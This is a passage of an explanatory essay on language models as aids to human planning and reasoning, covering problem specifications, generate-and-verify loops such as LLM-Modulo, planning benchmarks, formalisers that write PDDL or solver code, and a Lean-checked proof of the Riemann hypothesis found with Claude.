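# Language Models as Aids to Human Reasoning and Planning, and What Experts Must Specify

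## Cognitive aids, plans and problem specifications

A language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of everything before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by adjusting billions of numbers in the program until it predicts human writing well, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. The model can then draft a treatment plan, lay out a staff rota or look for mistakes in a statistical analysis. Many people use it as a *cognitive aid*, a tool, such as a pocket calculator or a pilot's checklist, that supports a person's thinking but leaves the decision to them.

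Whether a language model is an aid depends not on its internals but on who sets the goal, who proposes a way to reach it, who checks the proposal, and who decides. Suppose someone cooking dinner for six friends asks a language model for a menu and a timetable, reads both, changes the dessert and starts cooking. The model has made a proposal, and the host has done the rest. If the host gives the same model a payment card and permission to order the food, the model decides what to buy, even though the host still set the goal. If the host approves the shopping list without reading it, the host's decision is only a formality.

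*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decisions and found 17 distinct roles. An "implicit reasoner" points out relevant considerations but is instructed not to give an answer. A "decision scaffolder" breaks the decision into steps, a "second opinion" adds another view of the same case, and a "formalizer" turns the problem into variables and constraints. In the role called "model", the language model makes the prediction itself. Fifteen of the papers used the "model" role and only three used the formalizer, although a search for papers about "decision making" would miss a lot of planning research.

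*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent is software built on a language model that can also act, for instance by browsing the web or running code. In the paper's example, a user asks for help understanding the effect of generative AI on the US economy. The model, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the division of work changes. An operator decides to read reports first and look at data later, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan directly and can take over any step. A consultant can only comment, while the agent plans, does the research and revises its plan when the user objects.

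Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action. An agent probably shifts from aid to decision-maker within the consultant's level, where the user can still redirect the work but the agent makes many of the small choices.

### Plans and the five parts of a specification

In automated planning, "plan" has a stricter meaning than in everyday speech, where it can be any sensible list of intentions. *LLM+P* (2023), a paper on pairing language models with planning software, gives the standard definition. A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$ such that the preconditions of $a_1$ hold at the start, the preconditions of each later action hold in the situation the previous action produces, and every goal condition is true at the end.

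To apply that definition one needs a record of what each action requires and changes. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) writes a planning problem as a triple $\langle s_0, g, D \rangle$, where $s_0$ is the set of facts true at the outset, $g$ is the set of facts that must be true at the end, and $D$ is the *domain model*, a formal description of the possible actions. Each action $a$ has preconditions $pre(a)$, facts that it makes true, $add(a)$, and facts that it makes false, $del(a)$. It can happen in a situation $s$ only if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it then produces the new situation

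$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

In the dinner example, putting the chicken in the oven has the precondition "oven free". The action adds "chicken in oven" and deletes "oven free". If the next step puts the potatoes in the same oven, the list is not a plan, even if the recipes are good, because the oven is no longer free. Readers easily miss such clashes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper about what language models can contribute to planning, give the example of "wedding plans", which people who don't intend to carry them out readily mistake for complete plans.

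A *problem specification* is the statement of the problem that the plan is supposed to solve. It has five parts:

| Part | What it states | In the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the person wants, and what counts as better or worse | A good hot dinner for six friends at seven, as cheaply as possible |
| Constraints | What no acceptable plan may do | Spend more than £60; serve nuts, because one guest is allergic |
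| Starting facts | How things stand at the outset | It is four o'clock, there is one oven, a chicken is in the fridge |
| Actions | What the person can do, what each step needs and what it changes | Shopping takes an hour; roasting takes ninety minutes and a free oven |
| Test of success | How anyone could tell whether the plan worked | Six hot plates on the table at seven, a safe temperature inside the chicken, no nuts on any label |

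The triple covers the starting facts, the actions and the objective, at least as a bare goal. Constraints come from an older definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, in which the solver must find a path from an initial state to a goal state and some paths are forbidden. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) builds on this definition. The test comes from *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), which lists what makes a problem "well structured", starting with a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it.

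The objective of a problem is different from the test used to judge a solution, as Simon's chess example shows. The objective is to win. No program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so a chess program scores positions with an approximate formula and picks the move with the highest score, which can still be far from the winning move. The host has the same problem on a smaller scale. The objective is a good dinner, but the test is whether there are six hot plates at seven.

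Some problems are fully specified from the start. In the water-jug puzzle that Wray and colleagues use, the task is to measure out an exact amount of water with two unmarked jugs. The state is the volume in each jug, and the only actions are filling, emptying and pouring. If the jugs hold 5 and 3 litres and the target is 4, one plan, which anyone can check by hand, is to fill the large jug, pour from it until the small one is full, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, refill the large jug and top up the small one from it. The top-up takes 1 litre, which leaves 4 in the large jug.

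Few problems outside puzzle books are like this. Simon describes an architect who starts designing a house without a definite test of a good design and could never list all the materials worth considering, which in his example include ice and camel hides. New alternatives keep emerging during the work. Simon argues that nearly all real problems start out ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a *solver*, a program that searches for an answer to a formally stated problem.

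### A correct solution to the wrong problem

Suppose the host forgets to mention the allergy. The language model proposes chicken in almond sauce, at a cost of £48, with a timetable that meets each step's requirements. A *verifier*, a program or person that checks a plan against the specification, passes the plan because the specification doesn't include the allergy. The host serves dinner at seven, and the allergic guest goes to hospital.

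A better solver would not have avoided the almond sauce, because its input did not include the guest's allergy. With more computing power, it could only have found a cheaper way to make the sauce. Unlike older planning software, a language model may ask about allergies unprompted, because so much writing about dinner parties mentions them. But it cannot know that this guest is allergic unless somebody supplies the fact. When a plan passes the checking program in their experiments, Kambhampati and colleagues call it correct "by its model", which is a weaker guarantee than calling it correct.

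Errors in the other parts of a specification do similar damage. When a problem involves acting on the world, Simon requires the description of the actions to match the laws of nature exactly, but he observes that architects never achieve this. Their buildings can therefore differ from the plans. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody predicted how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

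Simon rejected the view that stating a problem is the only real work, using an argument he and Newell had made together. If that view were true, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem, since the person could reuse the same formulation for the rest. Yet someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly still finds the next game hard. Simon did grant that much of the effort goes into giving problems structure, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. The balance also shifts with the tools. If solvers improve and people still forget to mention constraints such as allergies, a growing share of the remaining failures will come from the specification.

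### From symbiosis to orthotics

Licklider (1960) complained in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that computers help only after someone has stated the problem. He wanted machines to take part in "formulative thinking", the trial and error by which people work out what they are asking, and quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that the hard part is finding the question. In 1957 Licklider had logged his own working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which included searching for information, plotting graphs and converting data from six experiments to a common measure. He saw the relations in the data as soon as he had the graphs.

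He admitted that this was a sample of one, but the division of labour he proposed has lasted. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, determine the criteria and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. He did not expect this arrangement to be permanent, because he thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. He guessed that the partnership might be useful for 15 years before then, but said it could be 10 or 500.

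In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He pictured an architect working at a screen with a computer as "clerk". The architect supplies the constraint that sun on the windows must not blind drivers on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart listed four classes of augmentation, which were artifacts, language, methodology and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with their artifacts, language and methodology.

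Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces two traditions back to these texts, with the computer as a colleague in Licklider's and a tool in Engelbart's. The contrast is useful but easy to exaggerate. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

Kambhampati and colleagues took a position closer to Engelbart's. They describe language models as giant external memories whose contents may be false, but which can serve as "powerful cognitive orthotics" if used correctly. An orthotic, such as a brace, supports a limb without replacing it. In their proposal, the model suggests candidate plans and external verifiers accept or reject them, while experts approve the domain model and end users fill gaps in the specification. They argued against letting language models plan alone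 using tests of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and those scores are now out of date. The need they see for human approval of the specification doesn't depend on the scores, though a stronger model may well draft a better specification too.

### Augmentation and synergy

Whether an aid helps depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two comparisons that people often confuse. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the AI than alone ($B > P$). *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either alone ($B > \max(P, A)$). Here $P$ is the person's score alone, $A$ is the AI's score alone, and $B$ is their score together.

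Suppose that in a study of 100 diagnostic cases, a person alone gets 60 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the person with the AI's advice gets 74. The advice added 14 correct diagnoses, which is augmentation. But involving the person also led to 6 fewer correct diagnoses than using the AI alone, so a report of the study could accurately emphasize either a gain or a loss.

A person who followed the AI on a random 70 per cent of cases would be expected to score 74, since $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 60 = 74$. No random mixture of the two can beat 80. To score higher, the person has to overrule the AI mainly when it is wrong, or the two have to reach answers together that neither would have reached alone.

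Real experiments have produced both patterns. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On a bird-identification task with an equally accurate AI, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, showing synergy because they did better together than either did alone. The hotel pattern is the usual one. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating synthesis of published experiments, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in that synthesis came with a score for the AI alone, without which an experiment cannot detect synergy.

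Augmentation is the relevant comparison when a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or when the AI's aims do not match human values. When handing over the whole job is a real option, synergy matters more, because without it the better of the two would do better alone. The scores still cover only part of the job. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose among options that the researchers had fixed in advance, and the researchers had also decided what counted as a right answer. An AI's score of 80 in such a study therefore measures how well it solves problems that somebody else has stated.

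## Proposing plans and checking them

The simplest way to use a language model on a stated problem is to ask it for a plan and check the result. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues based a design called LLM-Modulo on this idea, where LLM is short for large language model. They did not trust the models of the time to plan, but they thought the models guessed well, which is useful if the guesses can be strictly checked.

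### The generate-test-critique loop

LLM-Modulo works as a loop:

1. The language model receives the problem specification and instructions for formatting its answer.
2. It writes a candidate plan.
3. A converter, which may be another language model, rewrites the plan in the notation that each verifier needs.
4. The verifiers check the plan.
5. If every verifier of a hard constraint accepts it, the system outputs the plan and stops.
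6. Otherwise a controller program merges the criticisms into one message and sends it to the model, which tries again. If the allowed number of rounds runs out first, the system outputs nothing.

Hard constraints are those a program can check, such as whether the oven is free when the potatoes go in. For plans in the standard planning notation, Kambhampati and colleagues used a program called VAL, which steps through the plan using the domain model and checks that each action is possible at that point. Soft constraints concern style and preference, such as whether a robot's behaviour would make sense to the people around it. A language model may help judge these, because the guarantee of correctness doesn't depend on them.

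*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes part of one such exchange. A customer wants three days in Myrtle Beach, travelling from Washington, for at most $1,400. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, picks a flight, meals, a ride on the SkyWheel and a room called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The verifiers find that the stay is shorter than the room's minimum and that the breakfast on day three isn't in the data. They check the plan only against the simulated data, which apparently places the room in Myrtle Beach, so they don't flag that the Pratt Institute is in New York.

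The amount of detail in the criticism matters somewhat. When Gundawar and colleagues had the same small model look for meeting times, it did consistently worse when told only that a time didn't work than when given a list of every clash. Naming just the first clash worked about as well as listing them all.

### Why the verifiers supply soundness and the model completeness

A planning system is *sound* if every plan it outputs is correct, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever a correct one exists. Let $C$ be the set of candidates that the language model writes before its rounds run out, and $V$ the set of plans that the verifiers accept. The system can output only plans in

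$$C \cap V.$$

If $V$ contains only correct plans, every output is correct, even if the model picks actions at random, though it might then run for a very long time without producing a plan. Completeness depends on $C$, because when none of the model's candidates is correct, the system has nothing to output, and a better verifier can't help.

Extra rounds therefore help only where the model has some chance of success. If it has a 10% chance of producing a correct plan in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of at least one correct plan in ten rounds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Real rounds are not independent, because the criticism of one plan shapes the next, but early results followed this pattern. With VAL checking the plans, Kambhampati and colleagues reported 82% success within 15 rounds on Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and 70% on a delivery problem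 called Logistics. Success was only about 10% on a version of Blocks World with disguised names, for which the model could hardly produce a plausible candidate.

Gundawar and colleagues also widened $C$ directly by asking GPT-4o mini for several meeting times per round instead of one, which raised its score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

The guarantee is only as good as $V$, and two of Gundawar and colleagues' tasks show how $V$ can go wrong. In one, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but apart from a format check, the only verifier they describe tested whether each meeting was feasible. It would accept a timetable with three friends even if five were possible. The other task was to find a slot in several people's calendars. The original benchmark assumed that each problem had exactly one right answer, but some had several. Its marking code would have rejected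 valid slots, so they rewrote it.

Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether a language model could also do the verifying, using GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes found a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and moved on to a wrong one. Newer models may well check their work far better, which would make the loop of proposing and checking faster. But a guarantee would still need a check that someone has reason to believe cannot pass a bad plan.

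### Two jobs for people, and one to avoid

The language model drafts the domain model, which an expert has to correct and approve only once per domain. The end user fills the gaps in the specification once per problem, also with the language model's help.

Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the inner loop of reading each candidate plan and telling the model what to fix, partly because of the time it would take. Gundawar and colleagues' largest test had 1,600 trips with up to ten rounds each, so someone could have had to read 16,000 itineraries for each language model tested.

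The other reason is the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. It was actually watching its questioners, who unknowingly relaxed when the taps reached the right number. Similarly, a person who keeps prompting a model until the plan looks right may be doing the planning themselves. This is a strong warning for researchers who want to measure what a model can do, but it is weaker as advice to someone who wants a good plan, since that person needn't care whether they or the model did the planning. The practical danger is that the method only works for people who can recognise a good plan, and they may not notice how much it depends on that ability.

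People can still serve as verifiers. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their design to mission planning at NASA, where specialists and programs each check a proposed plan in their own area and certify that they found no problems.

### What the loop gained in 2024

Gundawar and colleagues ran the loop for up to ten rounds on four scheduling tasks, using models that are now long out of date:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
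|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a slot in shared calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Every score rose, some by a lot. But the verifiers were the benchmarks' own marking code, so the loop got its feedback from the same checks that graded it. The gains show what a language model can do when it has a verifier that exactly matches the test of success. Outside a benchmark, writing that verifier may take most of the effort. A model can do some of this writing too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote verifiers that, after minor fixes, performed as well as the originals, although a person still had to tell it what each one was for.

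The loop also failed to find a plan for about three quarters of the travel itinerary requests, although the benchmark's creators say people can solve all of them.

### Can language models plan?

Kambhampati and colleagues had designed the loop on the premise that language models cannot plan by themselves. Their main evidence was that, averaged over problems like those in planning competitions, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without error and reached the goal. Results varied a good deal, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of the time, solved 59% of 600 Blocks World problems. But it solved none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to ordinary planning software. This was the most telling result, because it suggested that the models were recalling plans they had read rather than working them out.

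They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model could hardly be reasoning about problems that need very different amounts of work, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave the premise a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocks World, lifts, planetary rovers and deliveries by lorry, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The largest Blocks World tasks had 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in a commonly used older benchmark. Each language model had one attempt per task and could not run code or use other tools. Its prompt contained the formal description of the domain and the task, two worked examples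 from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked every plan, and only valid plans counted.

For comparison, they gave three conventional planning programs 30 minutes per task. They then repeated the whole experiment with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, scrambled names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
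| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best of the planning programs, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 competition. It solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were scrambled. Memory may have helped, because its written reasoning often identified four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never identified, it lost only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved with the original names.

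So the claim that language models are unable to plan is out of date. The theoretical argument for it is also weak. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token (a piece of text), but one that reasons in writing before it answers can write more when the problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

The planning programs still have some advantages. They ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the rover tasks against 34 for LAMA, though it won easily on other tasks. Corrêa and colleagues tested only *satisficing* planning, in which any valid plan will do. Conventional planners are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

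Verifiers also remain useful, and the argument for including them has held up better than the argument against using language models as planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. Some of its answers were hundreds of steps long, and someone with only those answers would have had trouble telling which plans to trust without a tool such as VAL to check them.

### What complete task files leave for people to do

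One of the eight domains, Childsnack, involves making sandwiches for a group of children, some with allergies. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks, and the best planning program solved 31. The task file listed the allergies along with the other starting facts and the goal, so the model didn't have to discover them. The domain file defined every action. VAL checked the plans against those same files, so a missing allergy would have gone unnoticed, as it did at the dinner.

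With a specification this complete and a sound verifier, a person has little to add while the machine looks for a plan. Someone who wants a valid plan for 284 children's sandwiches would only slow the machine down by insisting on approving each step. People still have to decide beforehand what the files should contain, and afterwards whether a valid plan is good enough. Corrêa and colleagues see promise in language models' ability to work from ordinary language and incomplete specifications, but their experiment did not test it.

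### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has the most exact specifications of all, and in November 2026 it supplied the most striking case of a language model working towards one. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number $s$ with real part above 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and which mathematicians extend to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. The hypothesis is that everywhere else it is zero, the real part of $s$ is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Nothing in that statement is a matter of taste.

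People had also stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project, which wrote out the theory of the zeta function and added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The specification was therefore finished well before anyone had a proof to test against it.

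On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No person could have read the whole proof. Several independently written programs checked its logic, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts these programs, which are strictly literal, with language models, which work statistically. This difference makes having software check software less circular here than it sounds.

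Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the proof checker Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but can't confirm that the claim correctly states the famous problem. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* mentions, without naming them, other recent Lean proofs from OpenAI in which the statement or the assumptions turned out to be faulty.

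In a joint statement reprinted by IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the verifiers of Alpöge's proof say they put the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. People had to vouch for the definitions and a single sentence, while machines could check the 17 million lines of the proof.

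Alpöge's own account is the main source for how he and Claude divided the work. He chose to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov made in 1969 to prove an easier counterpart of the hypothesis, in a setting that behaves much like the whole numbers. The argument relied on a tool from calculus that fails for the whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that tool with a long series of transformations, and by his account Claude determined the length of the series. In his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

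For about six weeks, Alpöge steered the model from inside the loop, which LLM-Modulo would have prevented. The Clever Hans objection doesn't apply, because he used Lean to check the proof rather than judging it himself. His steering mattered at a stage when no program could have determined which approach would work. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, which would have been a good reason to doubt the proof if the verifier had been weaker.

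But mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes researchers trying to turn the code into explanations short enough for specialists to follow. Lean cannot check whether they have succeeded. Checking and understanding were also separate tasks in an earlier attempt at Anthropic, in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller result. A Lean version established that the result was true, and two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied it to understand what was new and how it related to earlier work.

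### Work that no program can check

A task is *verifiable* if someone can test an answer reliably and with little effort, and *open-ended* if nobody can. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the pace at which it transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models' capabilities improve. Judging open-ended work plausibly contributes to the delay, since people have to do it and more computing power doesn't make them faster.

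When a program can check answers, a model can make many attempts and keep one that passes, and its developers can use the same check to train the next model. Neither method works for a business strategy or a care plan for a dying patient, because the results may take years to judge and reasonable people may still disagree about them. Kambhampati and colleagues noticed a similar problem in research on self-criticism. Some of the reported successes came from tasks like essay writing, which have no formal measure of quality, so nobody could establish whether the model's criticism of its own work had helped.

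Bad work is dangerous when it is hard to spot and has serious consequences. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of engineering calculations that look fine, though the building will fall down in the first storm. Better models don't automatically solve this problem, because people give them harder tasks, which are often harder to judge.

Programs can check only part of most real work. A verifier can determine whether the trip to Myrtle Beach costs less than $1,400 and whether the room accepts short stays, but not whether the traveller will enjoy the SkyWheel. It makes sense to have programs check as much as possible, if only because that saves the traveller's attention for the rest. Problems arise when people judge an itinerary to be good just because it passed those checks.

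### Suggesting ideas to someone who is thinking

When there is no program to check the answer, the language model can only propose, and the person often has to verify. In *Interacting with Large Language Models* (2023), Salikutluk, Koert and Jäkel studied this arrangement using guesstimation, which is estimating a quantity that one can't look up, such as how many pizzas restaurants deliver in Darmstadt every day. The researchers knew the true answers to the questions in their main experiment, but the participants had to judge for themselves whether an approach was any good.

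The researchers began by finding out where people need help. Six students thought aloud while tackling ten such questions each, with a search engine and a calculator. They often swapped a question for a related one that was easier to answer. One student who couldn't find the weight of the average female student looked up the weight of the average woman instead. Students got stuck when they couldn't think of a swap or a way to break the question into parts. In 43 usable attempts, the researchers counted 78 times when a student was stuck or wished for a better idea.

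So they built a tool to supply the swaps. They gave 15 examples from the students' sessions to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and had it suggest related questions. When 23 judges saw pairs of suggestions, one from a person and one from GPT-3, they identified GPT-3's only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Forty people answered six questions each, three with the tool and three without. Most of them tried it, and some called it helpful, but their estimates were not significantly better with it. Nineteen of the 40 did better with the tool than without it, roughly what chance would give. Some participants said they had already thought of its suggestions. For a question about how many Brazilians use music streaming services, GPT-3 proposed finding out how many use Spotify. In an earlier round, six out of ten people had come up with the same idea unaided.

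The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a current model would have far more to offer than GPT-3. But a model that imitates human brainstorming better could fail in the same way. In LLM-Modulo, a wide range of candidates helps because one of them may be correct. A person who is stuck specifically needs a candidate they would not have thought of themselves. Salikutluk and colleagues concluded that brainstorming tools should complement people's associations instead of mimicking them.

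## Turning a description of a problem into a formal model

People can use a language model as a *formaliser* instead of asking it for a plan. The formaliser turns a person's description of the problem in ordinary words into a formal model, written as a file that a solver can read. The solver looks for a plan or an optimum, and the language model translates the result back into ordinary words.

A formal model is still useful even though the strongest language models can now solve many planning tasks without a solver. People can read and correct it, the solver can run it again when the numbers change, and many solvers can prove that no better answer exists. These benefits depend on the formal model describing the right problem. MIT AeroAstro's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*, an article about one such system, explains that the solver gives the right answer as long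 as its inputs are correct, so any mistakes come from the formulation.

### Planning files and optimisation models

Planning formalisers usually write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a PDDL specification has two parts. The domain file contains the domain model, with the types of object, the facts that can hold and the actions. The problem file lists the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal. For Blocks World, the domain file includes an action in which a robot arm lifts a block off the table:

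```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - block)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (arm-empty)) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (clear ?x))))
```

Here `?x` stands for any block, and "clear" means that nothing is on top of it. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and the block is clear and on the table. Afterwards the arm is holding the block, and all three conditions are false. If block B starts on top of block A, the arm can't pick up A, so the solver has to find a plan that moves B first.

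An optimisation model suits problems about amounts better than problems about sequences of steps. It states which quantities somebody has to choose, what to maximise or minimise, and which limits the choice must respect. Suppose an aid coordinator has ten trucks, each of which can carry 1,000 meals to camp North or 600 to camp South, and asks the formaliser to "deliver the most meals". If $n$ trucks go North and $s$ go South, the model is

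$$\text{maximise } 1000n + 600s \quad \text{subject to} \quad n + s \le 10,$$

where $n$ and $s$ are whole numbers, zero or above. The solver sends all ten trucks North, which delivers 10,000 meals. That is the right answer to the problem in the file, although camp South gets nothing.

### From a description to solver code

The system in the MIT article is LLMFP, short for LLM-Based Formalized Programming. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, illustrate it with a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and ships the coffee to three cafés as cheaply as possible. The user supplies the description, the figures and a question, such as what would happen if one café's demand rose by 23%. LLMFP then takes five steps:

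1. The *definer* lists the goal, the decisions and the constraints in ordinary language. Its prompt tells the language model to consider how each pair of decisions is related, in order to uncover constraints that nobody stated, such as that a roastery can't ship more coffee than it has roasted.
2. The *formulator* fills in a form for each variable, with its data source, its requirements and whether the solver has to find its value.
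3. The *code generator* writes a program for a solver called Z3. If the program crashes, the language model writes it again, up to five times.
4. The *result formatter* turns the solver's output into a plan and comments on whether the plan makes sense.
5. In the *self-assessment*, the language model reviews the definer's, formulator's and code generator's work, rewrites the earliest part it finds wrong and continues from there.

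The commonsense review is meant to catch errors that would be obvious to a person. For example, if the definer leaves out the constraint that amounts can't fall below zero, the solver can cut costs by shipping a negative quantity of coffee beans, because it uses only the constraints it is given.

Across nine tasks, five like the coffee problem and four step-by-step puzzles such as Blocks World, LLMFP found an optimal plan 83.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-preview, planning directly, did so about 46% of the time. On the coffee problem, removing the definer cut GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 8.6%. For the puzzles, Hao and colleagues skipped the search for unstated constraints because the descriptions already stated what every action needs and changes.

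Some failures came from ambiguity in users' questions. For example, some questions asked why the plan used a particular supplier for a particular roastery. A formaliser could test this by forcing that supplier into the plan or by ruling it out, but only ruling it out counted as correct. Hao and colleagues say these questions confuse people too. Adding one worked example for each kind of question improved the coffee results by 24.2% on average.

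Wray and colleagues wanted a formaliser that would work on unfamiliar problems. They gave a language model the role of a cognitive task analyst, someone who documents how experts do their work. Their prompts, some of which drew on George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, never mentioned the water-jug puzzles that the researchers used as tests. The language model had to describe the start, the goal and any impossible states, then act as a reviewer and correct its description. Next it defined and refined the actions, suggested rules of thumb to shorten the search, and proposed test cases. A person then coded the result for Soar, a general problem-solving program.

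Most conditions were run only once, so there is no success rate to report, but some of the cases are informative. The task in one puzzle was to measure 6 gallons with a 4-quart pail and a 9-gallon pail. Four quarts make a gallon, so one can fill the large pail and use the small one to take out a gallon three times. GPT-4 noted the conversion when it worked through the whole chain of prompts. When it formalised the puzzle in a single step, it ignored the units. When it tried to solve the puzzle directly, it noted the units but still treated the small pail as holding 4 gallons.

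The reviewing steps helped most, often by replacing a vague account of pouring with exact amounts. On a puzzle with jugs of 9 and 17 units, the rules of thumb cut Soar's search from over two million decisions to about 15,000. But the language model often generated advice against emptying a container, a step that most interesting water-jug puzzles require. The test cases were the weakest part, and none of them covered an obvious trap such as two pails of the same size.

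### Formalisers in 2024 and 2026

*LLM+P* (2023), one of the earliest of these systems, had the language model write only the problem file, while people supplied the domain file. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) asked the model for both. GPT-4o's files led to correct plans for 60 of 100 Blocks World problems, compared with 33 when it planned directly. On a version with nonsense names, it scored 70 by writing the files and zero by planning directly.

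Those descriptions rendered the PDDL almost word for word, and results got worse as the wording became more natural. A person who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing is on it, but the formalisers often left out the "clear" fact that states this, so the solver found no plan or a wrong one. Many weaker models failed before that point. No version of Meta's Llama 3.1, even the one with 405 billion parameters, produced a solvable pair of files in the main tests. One repeated mistake was to write "preconditions" where PDDL requires "precondition".

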